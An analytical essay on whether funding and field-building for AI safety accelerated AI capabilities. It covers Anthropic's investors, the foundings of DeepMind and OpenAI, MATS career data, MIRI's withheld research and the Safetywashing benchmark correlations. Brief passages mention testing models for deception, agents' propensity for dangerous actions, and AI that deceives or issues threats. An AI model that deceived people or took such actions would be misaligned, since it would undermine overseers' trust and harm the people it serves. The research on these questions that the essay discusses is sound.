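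Anthropic's early conduct helps explain the belief. It trained the first version of Claude, its chatbot, in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. Singh writes that the founders feared starting a race, which OpenAI then started with ChatGPT. In *Core Views on AI Safety*, published in March 2023, Anthropic explained that it rarely published research on capabilities because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". It was releasing Claude by then because the best publicly available models had nearly caught up. Anthropic was describing its choices so far and did not promise to stay behind, but a sympathetic reader could easily have taken the description for a lasting policy.

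A month later, TechCrunch published details of a presentation Anthropic had prepared for new investors. The company planned to spend $1 billion over 18 months on a "frontier model" ten times more capable than the most powerful AI of the time. Anyone who had invested believing that Anthropic would stay behind the frontier now had good reason to ask whether it still intended to do so.

Anthropic's products moved ahead of its rivals' in some respects. In July 2023 Claude could take in 100,000 tokens at once, and ChatGPT about 33,000. Many programmers preferred the Claude version released in March 2024 for large projects. In October 2024 Anthropic was the first to release a model that could operate a browser by itself, though not very well. Ellen lists these releases as evidence against the company but admits that none was a major advance on the best existing AI. Arguably, Anthropic had until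 then kept to the spirit of the early understanding, either by choice or because it had nothing much better to release.

Anthropic no longer stays behind the frontier of AI capabilities. If it did, it would not have needed the following measures. On 30 November 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also stopped the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse, and decided as an experiment to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

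The delay came less than two weeks after Anthropic went public, and it shows that the company will give up some commercial advantage for safety. However, forecasters expect the delay to postpone dangerous capabilities by only a few days, and smaller experiments continued in the meantime. Investors had some warning, since Singh had reported earlier in November that the founders told prospective shareholders they were prepared to hold back again, as they had in 2022.

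Even a written commitment might not have bound the company for long. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied safety measures to model capabilities, Anthropic promised to define the requirements for each level of danger before its models reached the level below. In May 2025 it treated Claude Opus 4 as a level-three model without having publicly defined level four. A spokesperson said that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed the system. Companies have to revise technical rules as they learn more, but investors should place less weight on a promise that the company can rewrite alone.

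If Moskovitz invested because of his belief and didn't ask for written confirmation, a donor assessing his funding record should count that against his judgement, even if Amodei encouraged the misunderstanding. If he would have invested anyway, the misunderstanding made little difference to his decision.

### A competitor or a good example

Ellen's harshest charge against Anthropic is that its founders sped up AI at OpenAI, then did so again by creating another company to compete on capabilities. He sees a pattern in which founders who distrust the leading laboratory start a new one, win the support of people worried about safety, and then come to depend on large technology companies. Tallinn invested in DeepMind before Google bought it. Open Philanthropy funded OpenAI, which took money from Microsoft, and Anthropic had received $8 billion from Amazon by the time Ellen wrote.

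Hao's account of the founding supports part of the charge. She reports that Amodei's group felt it had to leave OpenAI soon because the scaling laws implied that training a leading model would keep getting more expensive. The founders therefore planned from the start to build very large models, and could not have expected to study safety with small ones for long. Hao also thinks they left partly because Amodei wanted more control over the development of AI, and partly because they disagreed with OpenAI about safety.

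The size of the speed-up, though, depends on what the founders would have done otherwise. Many would probably have kept building models at OpenAI, which lost several of its best researchers when they left. Anthropic sped up the field to the extent that two companies could raise more money and hire more people than one could, and put pressure on each other. That seems likely, given the sums that Amazon and others invested, but Ellen does not estimate Anthropic's own effect.

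Anthropic's defenders argue that people who care about the risks should be among those building the most advanced AI. One of them replied to Ellen that if such people stay away, they delay the work only slightly and mainly leave it to researchers who care less. He asked how long the delay would have to be to make this worthwhile. The argument depends on careful people acting differently from others under commercial pressure. A new company also adds jobs for engineers of every outlook, so having careful people at Anthropic doesn't keep less careful people from working on the most advanced AI.

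Anthropic's influence on other companies is easier to observe. Amodei has said he wants a "race to the top", in which rivals copy one another's safety measures. After Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI and DeepMind soon issued similar policies. The British government had asked leading companies for such documents before its AI summit that year, so Anthropic doesn't deserve all the credit. Paul Christiano, who had joined the trust that helps choose Anthropic's board, thought such policies reduced risk and made effective regulation more likely, but were no substitute for it. Siméon Campos, a specialist in AI risk management, objected that they left out core parts of established risk management and gave a misleadingly rosy picture of the dangers.

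Anthropic's influence on legislation has been mixed too. In 2024 it opposed the first version of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. The company wanted the state to penalize developers after a disaster rather than for inadequate precautions beforehand. It gave the bill lukewarm support after legislators amended it, but the governor vetoed it. The following year Amodei publicly opposed a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, although few heads of AI companies had an interest in opposing it. He also recommended that state laws be limited mainly to transparency.

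The early investors had little control over any of this. By 2023 Anthropic needed more money than safety donors could supply, and investors' influence depends heavily on whether a company will want more of their money. Amodei made this point in a leaked memo about raising funds from Gulf states, where he worried that the prospect of future investment would give them "soft power". Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy sat on Anthropic's board until 2024. Those who joined the board later included Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix.

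On this evidence, Anthropic probably intensified competition at the frontier, and probably also made the other leading companies somewhat more careful. Ellen's claim that nothing else the founders did could make up for the harm is unproven.

### Profits and conflicts of interest

Even if the early investment brought powerful AI forward, Tallinn's later grants could do more good than the speed-up did harm, making the policy worthwhile overall. When he raised this possibility with Ellen, he did not claim to know the answer, and complained that "sign uncertainty sucks". The comparison should include only the extra grants that Anthropic's shares made possible, beyond what he could have given if he had invested elsewhere. If his record already includes those grants as successes, he can't count them again as compensation for the investment.

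Money may also fail to repair the harm done by accelerating AI capabilities. More grants can't give governments back a lost year for passing a law, or let a researcher finish ten years of study in five.

Dai's worry about bias now applies to far more people than the first investors. Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their shares, and the company has pledged another 5 per cent of its stock. Canelakes (2026) reports in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that the founders could withdraw their pledge, and that Anthropic will match some employees' donations by up to three to one. KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* describes nonprofits preparing to expand. Much of this money may go to causes other than AI safety. The company's fund, for example, is considering direct payments to groups of people and help for workers affected by AI. But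 InternetUA expects very large sums from Anthropic's 5,300 employees to reach the effective altruism movement, which gives high priority to risks from advanced AI.

The amounts depend on Anthropic's share price. At the opening price, the founders' pledge was worth about $150 billion, and by the end of the first day it had lost about $19 billion. That one-day loss is more than 40 times what Coefficient Giving spent on AI safety in 2025. If alignment research comes to rely on these donations, a strict law or a long pause that hurt Anthropic would also cut the field's budget. This would be awkward even for researchers who don't want the money for themselves, because it could pay for work they think is important.

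Anthropic's leaders seem to recognise the problem among their staff. According to Fortune (2026), interviewers ask job candidates how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares became worthless. The employee who disputed Ellen's account wrote down in advance what would make him resign, including a severe or wilful violation of the Responsible Scaling Policy. He also resolved not to count his pay or the donations he had pledged as a reason to stay or keep quiet.

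Tallinn's public warnings about extinction show that a large shareholder can still speak bluntly about AI in general. They are weaker evidence that he, or the groups he funds, would be as blunt about Anthropic. He and other donors could follow the employee's example by publishing the conditions under which they would sell their shares or call on the company to stop, and by leaving assessments of the investment to people who own no shares.

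## Building the field and the founding of AI companies

Anthropic's founders could turn to investors who cared about AI risk because a community of people with that concern already existed. Field-building enlarges that community. Funders pay for courses, fellowships, conferences and writing that introduce people to AI risk, hoping that some will spend their careers reducing it. But a few people in or near this community founded the leading AI companies, and others went to work there. If those companies count as results of field-building, then field-building may have sped up AI far more than any single grant did.

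Coefficient Giving spends heavily on this work, which it calls "capacity-building". Bergal (2026), in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, reports that the team she works on gave away more than $150 million in 2025. *Building the field of AI safety* estimates that the number of people working full time on risks from advanced AI grew from a few dozen in 2017 to over a thousand by 2025. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* attributes some of this growth to the rise of language models, but argues that the field would have grown much less without deliberate effort. 80,000 Hours gives careers advice and receives money from Bergal's team, so it has a stake in that conclusion.

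In 2023 Bergal's team asked a few hundred people who worked on catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, what had most influenced their careers. Sixty per cent listed a programme or organisation that the team funded as one of their top four influences. University groups were named most often, by 25 per cent. The answers show that these programmes reach people, but someone who names a university group might have found the field without it.

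### Introductions, books and founders

DeepMind has the best-documented link. In 2010 Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman wanted money to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do practically any mental task a person can. Few investors were interested. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis to the investor Peter Thiel. Thiel and his venture capital firm invested £1.4 million (about $2.25 million), and Thiel became DeepMind's first major investor. Jaan Tallinn's fund joined only in later rounds and ended up with about 1 per cent of the company.

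The community's influence on the founders' ideas is harder to establish. Legg had worried about AGI for years, and *Book Review*, a discussion of Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, describes him as Hassabis's link to Yudkowsky and other futurists. But it also says that Hassabis had decided to build AGI by the end of his doctorate, before he recruited Legg. Mallaby writes that Hassabis "was never part of the Singularity crowd" (quoted in *Book Review*), though he shared its assumption that a single careful project offered the best chance of safe AI. Yudkowsky's circle helped Hassabis find an investor and perhaps gave him some of his ideas about safety, but his ambition to build AGI doesn't seem to have come from them.

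Hassabis might have reached Thiel anyway, since he told Metz and colleagues that he had prepared for their meeting for a year. Interest in AI also grew quickly for other reasons. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton and two students at the University of Toronto showed that a neural network could recognise common objects surprisingly well. They then auctioned their services, and Google outbid Baidu and Microsoft with an offer of $44 million. By the end of that year Google and Facebook were both trying to buy DeepMind. Without Thiel's money DeepMind might have started a year or two later or not at all, but large companies would still have competed for AI researchers.

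Sam Altman made the boldest claim about Yudkowsky's influence. In a February 2023 tweet, reprinted by the newsletter Smoking Robot, he wrote that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He said that Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, had helped DeepMind get funded when hardly anyone took the idea seriously, and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been needling a critic, since Yudkowsky had been blaming him and others for endangering humanity. The DeepMind claim matches the reporting. Altman was present for OpenAI's founding, unlike Yudkowsky's critics, but the claim about it rests mainly on his word.

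Altman's writing from before he helped found OpenAI is better evidence. In two posts from 2015, reprinted in *Sam Altman's 2015 Blog Posts Machine Intelligence Parts 1 & 2*, he called superhuman AI "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" and asked governments to regulate it. He recommended *Superintelligence*, by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, as the best thing he had seen on the subject. He also mentioned thought experiments about keeping an AI in a box, which Yudkowsky had popularized. He thanked Dario Amodei, Holden Karnofsky and Luke Muehlhauser, among others, for reading drafts. Muehlhauser later sat on Anthropic's board.

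These posts show that Altman had read the community's work and knew some of its members, but not that either made him want to build AGI. Fortune (2025) quotes him as saying that people were afraid to talk to him in 2014 because he wanted to start an AGI project. Bostrom's book came out the same year, so the dates don't show whether Altman had this ambition before the book was published.

Elon Musk's path to OpenAI had even less to do with anything a funder paid for. A warning about AI did help to create the company, but it came from Hassabis, who was raising money for DeepMind. According to Metz and colleagues, Hassabis pointed out to Musk over lunch that superintelligent machines could follow people to Mars and destroy them there. Musk had not thought of this, and he soon invested in DeepMind to be closer to the technology. After Google bought DeepMind and Musk quarrelled with Google's Larry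 Page about whether AI would destroy humanity, he helped to start OpenAI as a rival.

Anthropic's founders had much closer ties to the field. Metz and colleagues write that the founders planned to build AI as effective altruists thought it should be done, with very tight controls. Their motives, first money and some early recruits came partly from the community that field-building had enlarged.

The foundings are also connected, since Musk and Amodei's group both acted partly out of distrust of an existing laboratory. TIME describes Safe Superintelligence, started by OpenAI's Ilya Sutskever, as at least the third company whose founders believed they could build superintelligence more safely than their competitors, and says the race has sped up with each new entrant. Mallaby adds that OpenAI hurried to release ChatGPT because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to launch a similar product.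 A small push in 2010 could therefore have had large effects, although money, rivalry and cheaper computing contributed at every step.

Few of today's field-building grants could have contributed to the founding of these companies. Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis to Thiel four years before the start of the period covered by Coefficient Giving's total of past grants. MATS, one of the largest programmes that Coefficient now supports, trained its first group in the winter of 2021–22, when all three companies already existed. A critic can hold the early writers and their funders partly responsible for DeepMind and OpenAI, but can't count that harm against a fellowship that started later.

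### The 2026 debate

Bergal published her case for field-building in March 2026 because she thought people in the field undervalued such work. In an appendix, she acknowledged that it can do harm by misrepresenting important ideas, alienating potential allies or empowering people who make the field worse, and she mentioned Sam Bankman-Fried. She didn't list faster AI progress among the harms, but readers soon raised it.

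One commenter argued that efforts to draw people to AI risk led, loosely speaking, to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. He wrote that field-building "has probably been strongly net negative to date" if those foundings count, but that it was not clear they should.

Oliver Habryka replied that anyone who traces the harms that far must trace the benefits equally far. If field-building gets the blame for every leading AI company, it should also get credit for a community that has a long public record of worrying about AI for unselfish reasons and that people now turn to for guidance. He thought this might outweigh the harm from acceleration, but he also found it "pretty plausible" that the net effect was negative.

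Altman praised Bostrom's book in 2015, the year he helped to found OpenAI. The same year, somebody gave Marius Hobbhahn a copy in his first week at university. Hobbhahn later received a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, attended MATS in 2023 and founded Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. If a funder of Bostrom's work claims some credit for Apollo, it should also accept some responsibility for OpenAI. In each case, it should first ask what would have happened without the book. It can leave out both companies if it considers both connections too remote.

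Habryka's rule prevents selective accounting but doesn't determine whether the total is positive. It is also difficult to apply in practice because a community's reputation is hard to measure, unlike a company with a founding date and a product. A sceptic may overlook the reputation, and a supporter can assign it almost any value.

Bergal agreed with Habryka. She also doubted that the acceleration had been large enough for a slower world to have gained many useful years. She thought people in that world would have faced the risks "more blindly and with less time to usefully prepare".

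Slower AI progress could leave less time to prepare if people would also have started preparing later. Suppose field-building brought powerful AI forward from 2034 to 2030, but also led people to begin serious preparation in 2015 instead of 2028. They would then have 15 years to prepare, compared with six without field-building.

However, the early years of preparation may be worth much less than the later ones. Forty people do 400 person-years of work in ten years, while a thousand people do more than twice as much in one year and have better models to study. Losing four years at the end could therefore outweigh gaining 13 at the beginning. This objection holds only if most of those thousand people would have joined the field without field-building, drawn by the models. Bergal's argument is plausible, but it depends on how quickly governments and scientists would have reacted to something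 like ChatGPT without years of warnings, and she offered her answer to that question as an intuition.

Habryka mainly complained that the debate lumped very different programmes together. He expected programmes to be bad if they mostly move people into jobs that reward them for building more powerful AI or gaining power themselves, and good if they put people where their main incentive is to help others understand the situation accurately. Bergal also recommended judging programmes individually. Individual judgements are more useful to a funder than a single verdict on field-building since 2010, because a funder can stop paying for one programme and continue with another.

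### Where trainees go

MATS is a good test because it publishes figures. It pairs aspiring alignment researchers with experienced mentors, and its backers have included Open Philanthropy and donors connected with the Survival and Flourishing Fund. In the debate over Bergal's post, a commenter quoted a survey in which 49 per cent of former trainees worked on AI alignment or control, 29 per cent did independent alignment research, and 1.4 per cent worked on capabilities. He left out the independent researchers and calculated that about three people had gone into capabilities for every hundred in safety.

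The figures match those that MATS published, but they are old and describe a small group. MATS surveyed people from its first four programmes in early to mid 2024, and 72 replied, or 46 per cent, so the 1.4 per cent is one person. MATS had first reported 7 per cent, then removed two people who had finished the programme too late for the survey and two who had answered too late. Keeping the late answers would have made the figure three out of 74, or 4.1 per cent, which MATS considered misleading because it would have left out other people who also answered late.

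The roughly 85 people who didn't reply matter more than this correction, because someone who had gone to build more powerful models might have been less keen to tell an alignment programme about it. If a tenth of them worked on capabilities, the true share would have been about 6 per cent.

A later comment, apparently from someone at MATS, said that eight alumni worked in safety for every one in capabilities, based on data tracking their careers over time. That means about 11 per cent of those in either kind of job work on capabilities, several times the share in the survey. The difference may come partly from people changing jobs and partly from how MATS classified them.

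Classification is difficult because many safety jobs are inside AI companies. When a reader asked about this, MATS said that people on the companies' safety teams had generally described their work as alignment or control, and that some had also ticked capabilities. The survey didn't report how many worked at such companies. One of the three people who ticked capabilities described the job as "Alignment and pretraining at Anthropic" (pretraining is the main stage of building a language model). Another was helping safety start-ups at a business incubator, which few critics would count as a harm.

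The label "alignment" describes a job's purpose, which may differ from its effects. The OpenAI researchers who developed RLHF would have ticked "alignment" in 2019, and their work helped to produce ChatGPT. One participant in the 2026 debate argued that methods which make today's models behave, but won't work on much more intelligent ones, may mainly help companies to deploy AI faster. On that view, part of the 49 per cent belongs with the 1.4 per cent. But a safety researcher at a company may prevent a dangerous release that an outsider would never have heard about. Survey designers could learn more by asking respondents separately about their employer and their daily work, and whether the company would otherwise have hired someone similar.

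The concentration of safety researchers at one company makes this more important than it was in 2024. *Have we already lost?* (2026) estimates that Anthropic now employs most of the field's talent, weighted by skill. It adds that the field doesn't really exist independently of the company, which one reader called an exaggeration because many other safety organisations exist. Another reader thought this might mean that organisations other than Anthropic and its close partners have little influence on events. Someone replied that this was plausible for technical work but false for governance and public opinion. Funders should also be careful when adding up careers across programmes, because several programmes may be claiming the same person. In a count of more than 600 participants and alumni of nine fellowships, about a fifth had attended more than one.

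### Effects at the margin today

Bergal expects field-building to speed up AI much less from now on than it may have in the past, because so many people with no interest in catastrophic risk now invest in AI. An introduction that led to $2.25 million in 2010 could help decide whether a company existed, while an additional engineer or investor today joins an industry that already has a great many of both.

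Safety is still a small field, so each newcomer adds proportionally more to it than to capabilities. One of Bergal's readers illustrated this with invented numbers. If 10,000 people work on capabilities and 1,000 on safety, and MATS sends 500 more to each, the ratio improves from 10:1 to 7:1. But the number of capabilities researchers also rises by 5 per cent, which could make AI arrive about 18 days sooner for every year they worked, if progress rose in proportion. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the 50 per cent increase in safety researchers achieves. The commenter from MATS thought that one typical new safety researcher does enough good to offset about 100 new capabilities researchers, and that 10 was not a crazy figure either. With eight alumni in safety for every one in capabilities, MATS does far more good than harm on both estimates. It would do net harm only if one capabilities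 researcher did more harm than eight safety researchers did good.

An average can mislead when a few people matter far more than the rest. Geoffrey Irving helped start DeepMind's work on large language models, and the next trainee with his ability could do something similar. Another could found a company, as Sutskever did in 2024. The next important approach to AI may be as unfashionable now as AGI was in 2010, and a community that takes strange ideas about AI seriously is a likely source of its first supporters. If unreliable models are the main thing holding companies back, hiring an alignment researcher may speed them up more than hiring another ordinary engineer.

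The amount of money also matters, because small effects add up over thousands of careers. Kairos, which runs a mentoring programme and supports university groups, had raised $50 million by September 2026, according to an announcement listed under *Building the field of AI safety*.

The benefits of training another person may also be shrinking. One of Bergal's readers guessed that half of those who start serious work on AI safety in the next year will never catch up with AI systems in research ability, and said they would therefore put less money into the earliest stages of recruitment. Bergal replied that people, including some university students, often begin useful work within a year of becoming involved. Others pointed out that the field also needs managers, recruiters and policy staff. The reader's objection applies less to these jobs, most of which also contribute less directly to building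 stronger models.

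## Research screened out or withheld to avoid spillover

The cases so far involve work that may have made AI more capable sooner. Other people have withheld promising ideas for fear of speeding up AI, and some funders decline proposals for the same reason. When restraint works, the speedup doesn't happen, so the restraint usually doesn't appear in a funding record, even though the people who held back gave something up.

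### MIRI's closed research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) made the best-known attempt to withhold research. In November 2018 its director, Nate Soares, announced in *2018 update* (Soares, 2018) that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". MIRI would keep results internal unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific benefit for safety. According to Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018), no prominent AI research group had done this before.

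MIRI was trying to clear up basic confusions about what it means for a machine to pursue a goal, and Soares thought nobody could predict where the answers would lead. He illustrated this with two older ideas. Interval arithmetic, which tracks the possible size of a computer's rounding errors, makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster, so its inventors could safely have published it. Probability theory can't sort pictures of cats by itself, but researchers relied on it to develop the neural networks that do. If MIRI's results turned out to be more like probability theory, publishing them might speed up AI years later.

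Soares also hoped that privacy would speed up MIRI's own work. Its researchers had been avoiding ideas whose consequences for capabilities they hadn't yet thought through. They reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew the discussion would stay private. The new policy let them explore ideas before deciding whether they were dangerous.

Soares expected secrecy to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit and judge researchers, since it would try out fewer collaborations. Outsiders could not build on its insights or correct its mistakes, donors would struggle to tell whether the work deserved support, and keeping secrets would take effort. The announcement contains a small example of the loss to other researchers. Soares said he had solved the original version of a problem MIRI had posed publicly in 2014, and that a paper would be out soon,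 "Or, at least, eventually."

Two years later, *MIRI 2020 updates and strategy* quoted Soares as saying that the research directions begun in 2017 had "largely failed". Most of MIRI's other research was also private by default, according to the same update. MIRI was not short of money and skipped its winter fundraiser, so the feared loss of donors had not yet done serious damage.

MIRI's policy of withholding research probably prevented very little acceleration. Soares had conceded that if existing deep learning was already close to human-level AI, MIRI's insights were unlikely to influence capabilities research. The later success of large language models suggests that this was roughly the case. Under the policy, other researchers could not learn in detail what MIRI had tried or why it had failed.

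Donors face a similar difficulty in judging private research. In a discussion of *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser*, someone asked why a rational funder should choose MIRI over other organisations. An employee, speaking personally, replied that the research push of 2020 and 2021 had been "absolutely the right bet" but had produced essentially nothing. Donors who can't see the research have to take the claim that it was the right bet on trust. In 2018 Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told Axios that MIRI's experiment would at least give the field data on the consequences of keeping research private, but the data are poor because the research stayed private.

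### Credit for steps not taken

Individuals have held ideas back too. In *What just happened?*, Richard Ngo praises Janus, a researcher who knew about chain-of-thought prompting more than a year before it became mainstream. Asking a language model to write out its reasoning before it answers, as this technique does, makes it better at problems with several steps. Ngo understands that Janus didn't publicise the technique widely because she was worried about accelerating AI. His account is second-hand, and it is hard to say how much delay her silence caused, since other people found the technique anyway. It may also have delayed some safety research, because people can monitor a model more easily when it writes out its reasoning.

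A member of the Alignment of Complex Systems group (ACS) in Prague responded to Ngo with a similar story. At a retreat in early 2023, ACS discussed giving language models a scratchpad to think on and building software around them to make them better at long tasks. These seemed like easy ways to make AI more capable, so the group wrote nothing about them and studied other things. He thought that if ACS had pursued the ideas, it might have grown and made its members richer and more famous. In fact, it had trouble keeping staff and raising money, and he concluded that one gets almost no credit "for steps not taken".

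The story doesn't prove that restraint caused the funding trouble, since many small research groups struggle for money. Another participant estimated that ACS had received around $2 million over the years, mostly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund and more recently from Coefficient Giving. The ACS member said its funding had increased in 2026 and the group was now growing fairly fast. If the ideas were as obvious as he remembers, other people would have had them within months.

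His general point is still right, because a record that lists only successes favours the less careful group. Suppose two groups each do safety research worth 50 units, and both think of a way to make AI agents more capable. One group drops the idea. The other publishes it, which does 30 units of harm but makes the group famous, so it hires better people and its safety research rises to 60 units. A funder that counts only successes gives the next grant to the second group. If the funder subtracts the harm, the second group's total falls to 30, below the first group's 50.

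Crediting the first group directly would be much harder because, as a participant in the discussion observed, anyone can claim not to have done something. He suggested giving negative credit to people who do harm, as a government might tax pollution. In the example, this would rank the groups correctly without anyone needing to know what the careful group had thought of. But it would not distinguish ACS from a group that never had a dangerous idea, which matters to a donor who wants to know whether a group can be discreet.

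Another participant proposed a way for researchers to prove they had withheld an idea. They could publish a hash of it, a short code computed from the text, and reveal the text once someone else had made the discovery. Anyone could then check that the text matched the hash, but nobody could have worked out the idea from the hash alone. Someone who had considered doing this for his own ideas decided it wasn't worth the effort, because proving that he had a good version would take a lot of writing and perhaps experiments. Most ideas for improving AI fail when somebody tries them, so a withheld idea deserves only a fraction of the credit that an avoided breakthrough would.

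Some researchers take a middle course. They reason that if an idea is true and important, companies will have to discover it on the way to powerful AI. They therefore keep quiet until someone else publishes it, and only then openly discuss safety research that depends on it. This does little harm when the safety research can wait. It works badly for problems that take many years to solve, because the researchers lose the collaborators they would have had in the meantime.

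Participants also disagreed about how long people can keep turning down money and status. The ACS member thought that most people in this position gradually come to believe the well-paid work is harmless or even helpful, rather than knowingly choosing to do harm for a high salary. Another commenter replied that anyone who keeps the danger of extinction firmly in mind will find such offers easy to refuse. Ngo expected communities that give credit for restraint to achieve more in the long run, even if they stay smaller. If the ACS member is right, funders who want careful groups to survive will have to pay for it, for instance by giving them steadier support than their publications seem to justify.

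### How grantmakers screen proposals

Funders can also try to prevent spillover before they pay for research. In 2023 a potential donor told the Long-Term Future Fund that they would have given it $300,000 to $400,000 that day if they had not worried that AI safety was really a front for advancing capabilities. One of the fund's managers replied that he and his colleagues were aware of this danger. He tried to flag possible harms in the fund's grants, but he left most alignment grants to colleagues with more technical knowledge, and possibly none of his flags had been about capabilities. The fund had also not tracked its harmful grants very well. He could not give a list of its ten worst grants in hindsight with estimates of the damage, although the fund was working on this.

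A second manager argued that safety research was less dangerous than critics assumed. He found that people from the safety community had made the overwhelming majority of their capabilities advances while trying to improve capabilities, not as a side effect of alignment research. GPT-3 was one example. The only exception he saw was applied work on RLHF, which had helped make language models commercially viable. He also guessed that research aimed at a goal is perhaps ten times as effective as research that advances it incidentally.

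Suppose there are 1,000 safety researchers and 10,000 capabilities researchers, and that each safety researcher contributes a tenth as much to capabilities as someone working on them directly. Together, the safety researchers would contribute as much to capabilities as 100 capabilities researchers, an increase of 1 per cent. If progress rose in proportion, AI would arrive between three and four days sooner for each year they worked.

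The manager's argument gives a good reason to worry more about where grantees go to work than about what they publish. It is less reassuring about rare large effects, because he was counting cases, and a single exception as important as RLHF could outweigh hundreds of harmless projects. The factor of ten was also a guess about the average, which doesn't help a grantmaker spot the unusual project.

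He added that refusing a grant can also speed up capabilities work. He knew of people who were applying to Anthropic's capabilities teams because they wanted a reasonably secure job close to safety and little else was available. He thought a good share of them would have been less likely to join such a company if the fund had been able to support them. A funder that rejects a slightly risky proposal should therefore ask what the applicant will do instead.

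The US National Science Foundation's safety programme had a written rule excluding proposals that would increase safety "primarily as a downstream effect of improving standard system performance metrics", such as accuracy on ordinary tasks. One reader took this to exclude research with a high risk of spillover. Another pointed out that the rule is narrower. It excludes work that makes a system safer only by making it more competent, but may allow tools for understanding models that turn out to be more useful for capabilities than for safety. RLHF would probably have passed, since its developers wanted models to do what people asked and were not mainly trying to raise accuracy on standard tests.

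The UK's Alignment Project funded 60 of the more than 800 applications it received in its first round. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* says staff assessed every submission for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's ability. They then helped 101 shortlisted applicants improve their plans before expert reviewers and a moderation board decided which to fund. The five criteria do not include spillover, though a reviewer could raise it when judging relevance.

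One of the funded projects shows why a separate question might help. Two Stanford researchers, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli, are studying a training method whose results should be easier to predict, which could help developers steer models towards safe behaviour. They will also test whether a change to the transformer can "speed up convergence and improve performance", which could let companies train models faster. The gain in predictability may well justify that effect, but reviewers can only weigh the two if they ask about both. OpenAI, which would benefit from faster training, has contributed £5.6 million to the fund.

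Coefficient Giving funds some research that is useful for both AI safety and capabilities. Its *Capability evaluations are not on track* identifies gaps in the science of testing AI, including how capabilities grow with scale and how much developers can improve a model after its main training. Regulators need this knowledge to judge whether a model might become dangerous after its release, but developers could also use it to decide which improvements to make.

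The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research on cooperation among AI systems and people, tells applicants that abilities useful for cooperation can also be used for harm. An AI system that understands other agents well can use that understanding to cooperate with them or to deceive them, and one that can make binding promises can also make binding threats. The foundation therefore wants research that advances cooperative abilities more than it advances abilities with harmful uses, and it especially values measurements that can distinguish between the two.

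### A measurable test

A group led by the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit in San Francisco, devised such a measurement. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether models that do well on safety benchmarks, or standard tests, are simply the more capable ones. If they are, a company can train a larger model and advertise its higher score as progress on safety, and a researcher can make a similar claim in a grant application.

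They began with the scores of several dozen language models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics, medical knowledge and common sense. After putting the scores on a common scale, they used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination that best captured the differences between models. This combination served as each model's capabilities score and accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation among chat models. For each safety benchmark, they then calculated how closely the models' ranking on that benchmark matched their ranking by capabilities score. A correlation of 100 per cent means the two orders are the same, −100 per cent means they are reversed, and zero means they are unrelated.

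| What a high score means | Benchmark | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Recognises everyday moral considerations | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoids common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Gives answers that judges prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Answers very hard science questions | GPQA | 77.7% |
| Resists jailbreaks written by people | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
| Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
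| Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP, biosecurity | −87.5% |

Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 40 per cent as low. For comparison, the tests of general ability correlated with one another at an average of 67.5 per cent. About half of the safety benchmarks were strongly correlated with capabilities. GPQA is on the list of safety benchmarks because researchers use it to study scalable oversight.

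Small choices in measurement matter a great deal. Two common ways to test whether a model knows how confident it should be give opposite results. The Brier score has a correlation of 95.5 per cent with accuracy, while the root-mean-square calibration error has a correlation of only 20.1 per cent. The reason is that the Brier score adds together two things:

Brier score = average of (p − c)² + average of p(1 − p),

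where c is the model's stated confidence and p is how often it is right when it states that confidence. A lower score is better. If one model is right 60 per cent of the time and always says 60 per cent, the first term is zero and the second is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If another is right 90 per cent of the time and says so, its score is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Both models judge their own reliability perfectly, but the more accurate one gets a much better score.

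For a grantmaker, a high correlation mainly suggests that the grant may be unnecessary. If larger models will do better on a safety problem anyway, a funder can't claim much credit for the improvement. A high correlation is weaker evidence of harm, because it describes a benchmark across many existing models and doesn't measure what a particular project would add to capabilities. A project with a low correlation can still be harmful. For example, a filter that blocks jailbreaks doesn't improve a model's reasoning, but it may lead a company to release a stronger model earlier. Ren and colleagues also left out areas without established benchmarks, including transparency, where many alignment funders spend money.

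Later studies support checking but show that the numbers are fragile. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests how readily AI agents take dangerous actions, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between models' safety and their ranking on a popular leaderboard. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) audited four safety benchmarks for agents. In one of them, R-Judge, models decide whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. A program that always answered "unsafe" would have beaten five of the 21 models on the benchmark's main score.

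Wang and colleagues also measured how often models correctly recognised harmless records. The correlation between this measure and general knowledge was 0.85 across their first nine models, but 0.16 across 20 models. A funder with a 40 per cent cut-off for this correlation would have rejected work on the measure at first and accepted it later, although the research had not changed.

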